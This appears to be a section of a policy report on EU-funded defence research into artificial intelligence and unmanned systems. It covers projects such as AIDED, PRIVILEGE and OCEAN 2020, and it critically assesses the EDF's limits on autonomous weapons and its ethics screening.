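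The Commission also intends AGILE to test features of the European Competitiveness Fund, its proposal for supporting industry, including defence, under the 2028–2034 budget. These include more flexible ways of finding and selecting projects. As with PADR, the EU would be using a small programme to prepare a much larger one and would have little time to learn from it, because AGILE would run only under the current budget, which ends in 2027.

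## The artificial intelligence and autonomy projects

About half of PADR's project money went to work on artificial intelligence or unmanned vehicles. AIDED, SPINAR and PRIVILEGE, which were mainly about AI, had combined budgets of €4.3 million, or 5 per cent of the €85.5 million total for all 18 projects. OCEAN 2020, ARTUS and INTERACT, which were about unmanned vehicles, had €38.5 million, or 45 per cent. Most of this was for OCEAN 2020, a naval project that accounted for more than 41 per cent of the total.

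| Project | Aim | Budget | Manager | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDED | Detecting explosives with AI and robots | €1.5 million | Agency | Field demonstration in September 2023 |
| SPINAR | Neural-network hardware for radio signals | €1.4 million | Commission | Still running at the end of 2022; results restricted |
| PRIVILEGE | Training AI on confidential military data | €1.4 million | Commission | Finished in April 2023 |
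| OCEAN 2020 | Naval surveillance with unmanned craft | €35.5 million | Agency | Two sea trials |
| ARTUS | Ground robots that support infantry | €1.5 million | Agency | Demonstration with two robots |
| INTERACT | Common standards for unmanned systems | €1.5 million | Agency | Recommendations and a roadmap |

### AIDED: finding explosives

Improvised explosive devices, or home-made bombs, are hard to detect because they vary so much in shape, size and construction. *A multi-robot system for the detection of explosive devices* (Hasselmann, Malizia and colleagues, 2024) explains that most have a main charge, a trigger and a container. The container may be a piece of rubbish, and the trigger may be a radio, a tripwire or a timer. A metal detector will miss a bomb with little metal in it.

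According to the European Defence Agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Explosive Devices (AIDED)*, the AIDED project combined several sensors, including a metal detector, ground-penetrating radar, infrared or thermal cameras, and an instrument that fired a laser at a surface and identified the material from the light it gave off. The researchers trained neural networks to interpret the signals, then combined the sensors' findings so that one could correct a false alarm from another. They also used AI to plan the search, divide it among ground robots and drones, and help the robots find their way without satellite navigation. The aim was to quickly mark a safe path through a dangerous area.

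Space Applications Services, a small Belgian company, led the project and received about €596,000 of the €1.546 million grant. Its partners were City University of London, Belgium's Royal Military Academy, Spectral Industries from the Netherlands and SPH Engineering from Latvia. Work began in October 2021 and was due to last 27 months.

The final demonstration took place on 7 September 2023 at the Belgian army's bomb disposal centre. One drone and two ground robots searched rural and urban settings for mock explosives without a person steering them. Army Recognition's *EDA-monitored Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Explosive Devices project goes forward* (2023) reports that the team trained a separate network for each type of sensor, using data its members collected and labelled during the project. The labelling took a long time, but without it the team could not have measured whether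 the AI was improving.

The trials also showed that damp soil interfered with some sensors, as did the movements of the robot carrying them, which is a problem for a radar mounted on a drone. The equipment worked poorly in high temperatures, and the robots' navigation was not always precise enough.

AIDED reached the level its call had set, TRL 3–4, which means a working proof of concept. Army Recognition does not report how many of the mock devices the robots found or how often they raised false alarms. A bomb disposal unit would need both numbers before relying on the system. Humanitarian mine clearance, which aims to remove every device, would need a detection rate close to 100 per cent. The demonstration is good evidence that the robots could search together, but much weaker evidence that they could find bombs reliably.

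### AIDEDex and testing by competition

The EDF is funding a continuation of AIDED, called AIDEDex, with €5 million, more than three times AIDED's grant. The project runs for four years from December 2023. Space Applications Services and the Royal Military Academy remain from AIDED, joined by four new partners from Germany, Spain, Denmark and Croatia.

The design paper by Hasselmann and colleagues describes a search by six robots. Two small, fast drones map the area and look for visible threats. A larger drone then flies low over the ground with radar and infrared cameras, while two small ground vehicles take metal detectors to the most suspicious places. Finally, a tracked vehicle with a robotic arm drives to the likely finds, X-rays them and analyses their chemistry with a laser spectrometer. Because the work is divided, the slow, heavy sensors go only where the quick ones have found something,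 and the search can continue if one robot blows up.

In the initial design, the robots send their data to a command centre, where an operator supervises the mission on a map of probable threats. If the radio link fails, the whole system may fail. The team therefore eventually wants a swarm of robots that share data directly and organise the search among themselves. This is harder than programming a swarm of identical machines, because each type of robot has different sensors and a different job.

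The Royal Military Academy's *AIDEDex* describes a more independent system that would need only the boundary of the search area and could plan the rest. Its robotic arm might grip a device or cut its wires. A 2025 publication listed there, by Maroulis and colleagues, compares three ways of planning the network of routes for a large fleet of robots and finds that dividing the open ground into triangles worked best. This result helps with moving the robots around, but it does not answer the question from AIDED of how well they recognise a bomb.

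The way the EDF organised the project should help to answer that question. AIDEDex is one of four projects competing in a "technological challenge", in which a separate organiser sets the test procedures in advance, in consultation with the teams, and measures all four in the same place every year. A team therefore cannot choose a test that suits its robots, and governments can compare four approaches to the same problem. The format borrows from robotics competitions run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. AIDED's consortium, by contrast, demonstrated its own system in a single event.

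### AI for radio signals and secret data

The Commission managed SPINAR and PRIVILEGE as part of its trial of direct management. Teams from France, Portugal and Belgium worked on SPINAR, which aimed to build a hardware neural network that would process radio signals using spin, a magnetic property of electrons. Such hardware can process a radio signal without first converting it into digital data, which saves power in equipment that soldiers carry or that has to fit into a small drone.

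PRIVILEGE addressed a general difficulty with military AI. Models usually improve with more training data, so allies could gain by pooling theirs, but military data is often secret. In Intracom Defense's *PADR 2019 PRIVILEGE Project Final Review Completion* (2023), one of the partners calls unrestricted sharing between military partners "currently unthinkable", even for small exercises.

The project combined several techniques that allow partners to train a model together without handing over their data. In federated learning, each country trains the model on its own computers and shares only the resulting changes to it. Those changes can still reveal something about the data, so the researchers added other protections. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. In a method called PATE, several "teacher" models, each trained on one partner's private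 data, vote on how to label new examples. A "student" model then learns only from the combined votes. Verifiable computing lets one partner check that another has calculated correctly.

Thales of France coordinated the PRIVILEGE project with the French research body CEA, the Czech academic network CESNET and the Greek company Intracom Defense. The European Commission's *PRIVacy and homomorphIc encryption for artificiaL intelligence* (2023) gives a planned length of 24 months from December 2020. The project ended in April 2023, according to CESNET's *Project PRIVILEGE finished in April 2023* (2023), so it overran by about five months. The partners presented their results to the Commission's project officer in Paris that June.

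### Unmanned vehicles on land and at sea

ARTUS developed ground robots to carry loads or keep watch for infantry platoons in mountains and forests. Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation led the project from February 2021 to January 2023, with the French research centre ONERA, the German arms company Diehl Defence and the small Austrian firm charismaTec. The European Defence Agency's *EDA-managed project develops demonstrator for intelligent swarm of robots* (2023) reports that one operator could direct the group by setting a path or a pattern of movement, or by having the robots follow a person or another vehicle. The robots avoided obstacles and each other, and the group could continue if one broke down or lost contact. The demonstrator had only two robots, so it could not show how the software would handle a larger swarm.

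INTERACT addressed the lack of common standards for unmanned vehicles. Each manufacturer has used its own, so a control station made by one company often cannot operate a drone made by another. The project brought together 19 organisations, including the main European manufacturers, under another Fraunhofer institute. They proposed to build on existing NATO standards, but *Interoperability of armed forces unmanned systems*, a 2023 conference paper on the project, identifies the lack of a NATO standard for controlling unmanned systems across air, land and sea as a major gap.

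The consortium tested its recommendations in a tabletop exercise in March 2023 and drew up a roadmap towards a full standard. The European Defence Agency's *EDA-led project shapes standards for unmanned systems* (2023) says the exercise showed that the recommendations were reliable. That is generous, because a tabletop exercise involves no vehicles and the roadmap calls for further work to validate the standard.

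OCEAN 2020 was a larger project. Leonardo, the Italian defence company, led 43 participants and received €5.8 million, the largest share. The participants included five defence ministries and the Lithuanian armed forces. They aimed to connect unmanned aircraft, boats and submarines to naval fleets, and to combine what all of them detected into a single picture for commanders.

The consortium held its first sea trial in the Gulf of Taranto, off southern Italy, in November 2019. It involved nine unmanned craft and six naval units from Italy, Spain, Greece and France, according to the European Defence Agency's *Largest EU funded defence research project tested in the Mediterranean Sea* (2019). The second took place off southern Sweden in August 2021, with 12 unmanned craft and four naval vessels. Leonardo's *OCEAN2020* (2021) reports that participants sent data from the craft to the ships' combat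 systems and on to a prototype EU maritime operations centre. In rain and strong wind, an unmanned helicopter sent live video to a Lithuanian patrol ship, whose crew used the video to guide special forces.

The European Court of Auditors credited the OCEAN 2020 trials with proving the concept of the operations centre. The EDF's 2022 calls included a topic that builds directly on the project, on swarms of underwater craft working with crewed vessels. Of PADR's six projects on AI and autonomy, OCEAN 2020 came closest to real military use, partly because navies took part from the start and partly because it received more than 20 times as much funding as any of the others.

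OCEAN2020 was also the project most clearly connected to weapons. Its second sea trial included the "engagement" of several surface threats. Earlier, in March 2021, 12 simulation centres had rehearsed scenarios too complex to stage at sea. In describing these scenarios, the European Defence Agency's *Third simulation trial for OCEAN2020 project* (2021) mentions guns and missiles on unmanned aircraft and boats.

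### Later projects under the EDIDP and the EDF

The EDIDP took unmanned systems closer to production. Its best-known project in the field, iMUGS, was led by the Estonian company Milrem Robotics and received €30.6 million to develop a standard unmanned ground vehicle that could carry different kinds of equipment. A later EDIDP project, Panoptis, is an unmanned platform that monitors an area of sea. It costs €19.5 million, of which the EU pays up to €12.8 million, and involves 16 companies from seven countries. The platform passed its acceptance tests in Greek waters in late May 2026, according to Janes (2026).

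The EDF's first calls, in 2021, funded COMMANDS, a project on cooperation between crewed and unmanned ground vehicles, and two military AI projects, FaRADAI and KOIOS. Both AI projects aim to build systems that learn from few examples, because armed forces rarely have the huge datasets that civilian companies use. The Commission manages all three projects.

The technological challenges began with the search for hidden explosives, and more recent calls have added AI and autonomy. *Technological Challenges*, a page of the EU Defence Innovation Scheme (EUDIS), lists self-navigating drones among the subjects for 2024. The 2025 challenge was about AI systems that can hold a dialogue with people while protecting private information, a problem related to the one PRIVILEGE studied. For 2026 the Commission offered €23 million to teams using swarms of small robots and drones to give soldiers a picture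 of their surroundings, and €7 million to the organiser of the tests. Nearly a quarter of the money is therefore for measuring whether the technology works, and PADR had nothing comparable.

Ordinary calls also cover autonomy. In the 2025 calls, the European Commission set aside €10 million for systems that could assess wounded soldiers and evacuate them without a human crew.

### The limit on autonomous weapons

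Article 10(6) of the EDF Regulation bars the fund from supporting any technology that international law prohibits. It also bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow "meaningful human control" over the choice of targets and the decision to attack in strikes against humans. Early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes remain eligible.

There are good reasons for that exception. A ship may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and a defence that waits for human approval may fail. Shooting down a missile is also less likely to kill the wrong person than attacking a group of people.

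But the wording requires only the possibility of human control, so a weapon could fall outside the ban if an operator is able to intervene, even if that operator normally lets it act alone. The Regulation does not define "meaningful", and an operator who has two seconds to reject a target chosen by software has little control. The ban also applies only to strikes against humans. The European Parliament's 2018 resolution on autonomous weapons had called for an international ban without that restriction.

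OCEAN 2020 predates the EDF, so the rule did not apply to it, but its second trial illustrates the rule's limits. Leonardo describes the surface threats in that trial as fast uncrewed boats. A weapon designed to attack only such boats would fall outside the ban, however little control a person had over it. A weapon that attacks crewed vehicles or ships is a harder case, because its designers could say that its target is the vehicle or ship, even though the attack would kill the crew.

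AIDEDex, ARTUS and PRIVILEGE raise no such difficulty because none of them is a weapon, but their results could still contribute to one. Software that lets robots divide up an area, recognise objects and keep working without a radio link would also be useful in an armed swarm, and a rule about a project's purpose can do little to control later uses of its results.

### Ethics screening

Article 7 of the Regulation also requires applicants to assess the ethical issues in each proposal. The Commission then screens the proposal with independent experts before the grant agreement is signed, and sends serious or complex cases for a fuller assessment. It can add conditions to the grant agreement, check on a project while it is running, and reject or end one that is ethically unacceptable. Unlike in PADR, the Commission carries out these checks even for projects that the agency later supervises.

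These powers are substantial on paper. Independent experts can catch problems that applicants missed, and the Commission can stop the funding. The programme committee's opinion on the winning proposals is another check.

The process is weakest at the start, because applicants have an interest in describing their project as unproblematic and the experts rely largely on what applicants tell them. The screening also comes after the Commission has chosen the topics. If ENAAT is right that arms companies helped to shape the wording of the calls, then industry influences both the calls and the initial descriptions of the projects. The governments' vote on the topics only partly addresses this, because governments are also the future buyers and may be no more willing than the companies to rule out a useful weapon.

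Outsiders can check little of this because defence projects often involve classified information. The EU's AI Act, which imposes safety and transparency requirements on civilian systems, does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes.

The EDF's rules also apply only to what the fund pays for. A government that buys a system developed from an EDF project decides how much autonomy to give it. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that have joined it to review the legality of new weapons, but each state carries out its own review and need not publish the result.
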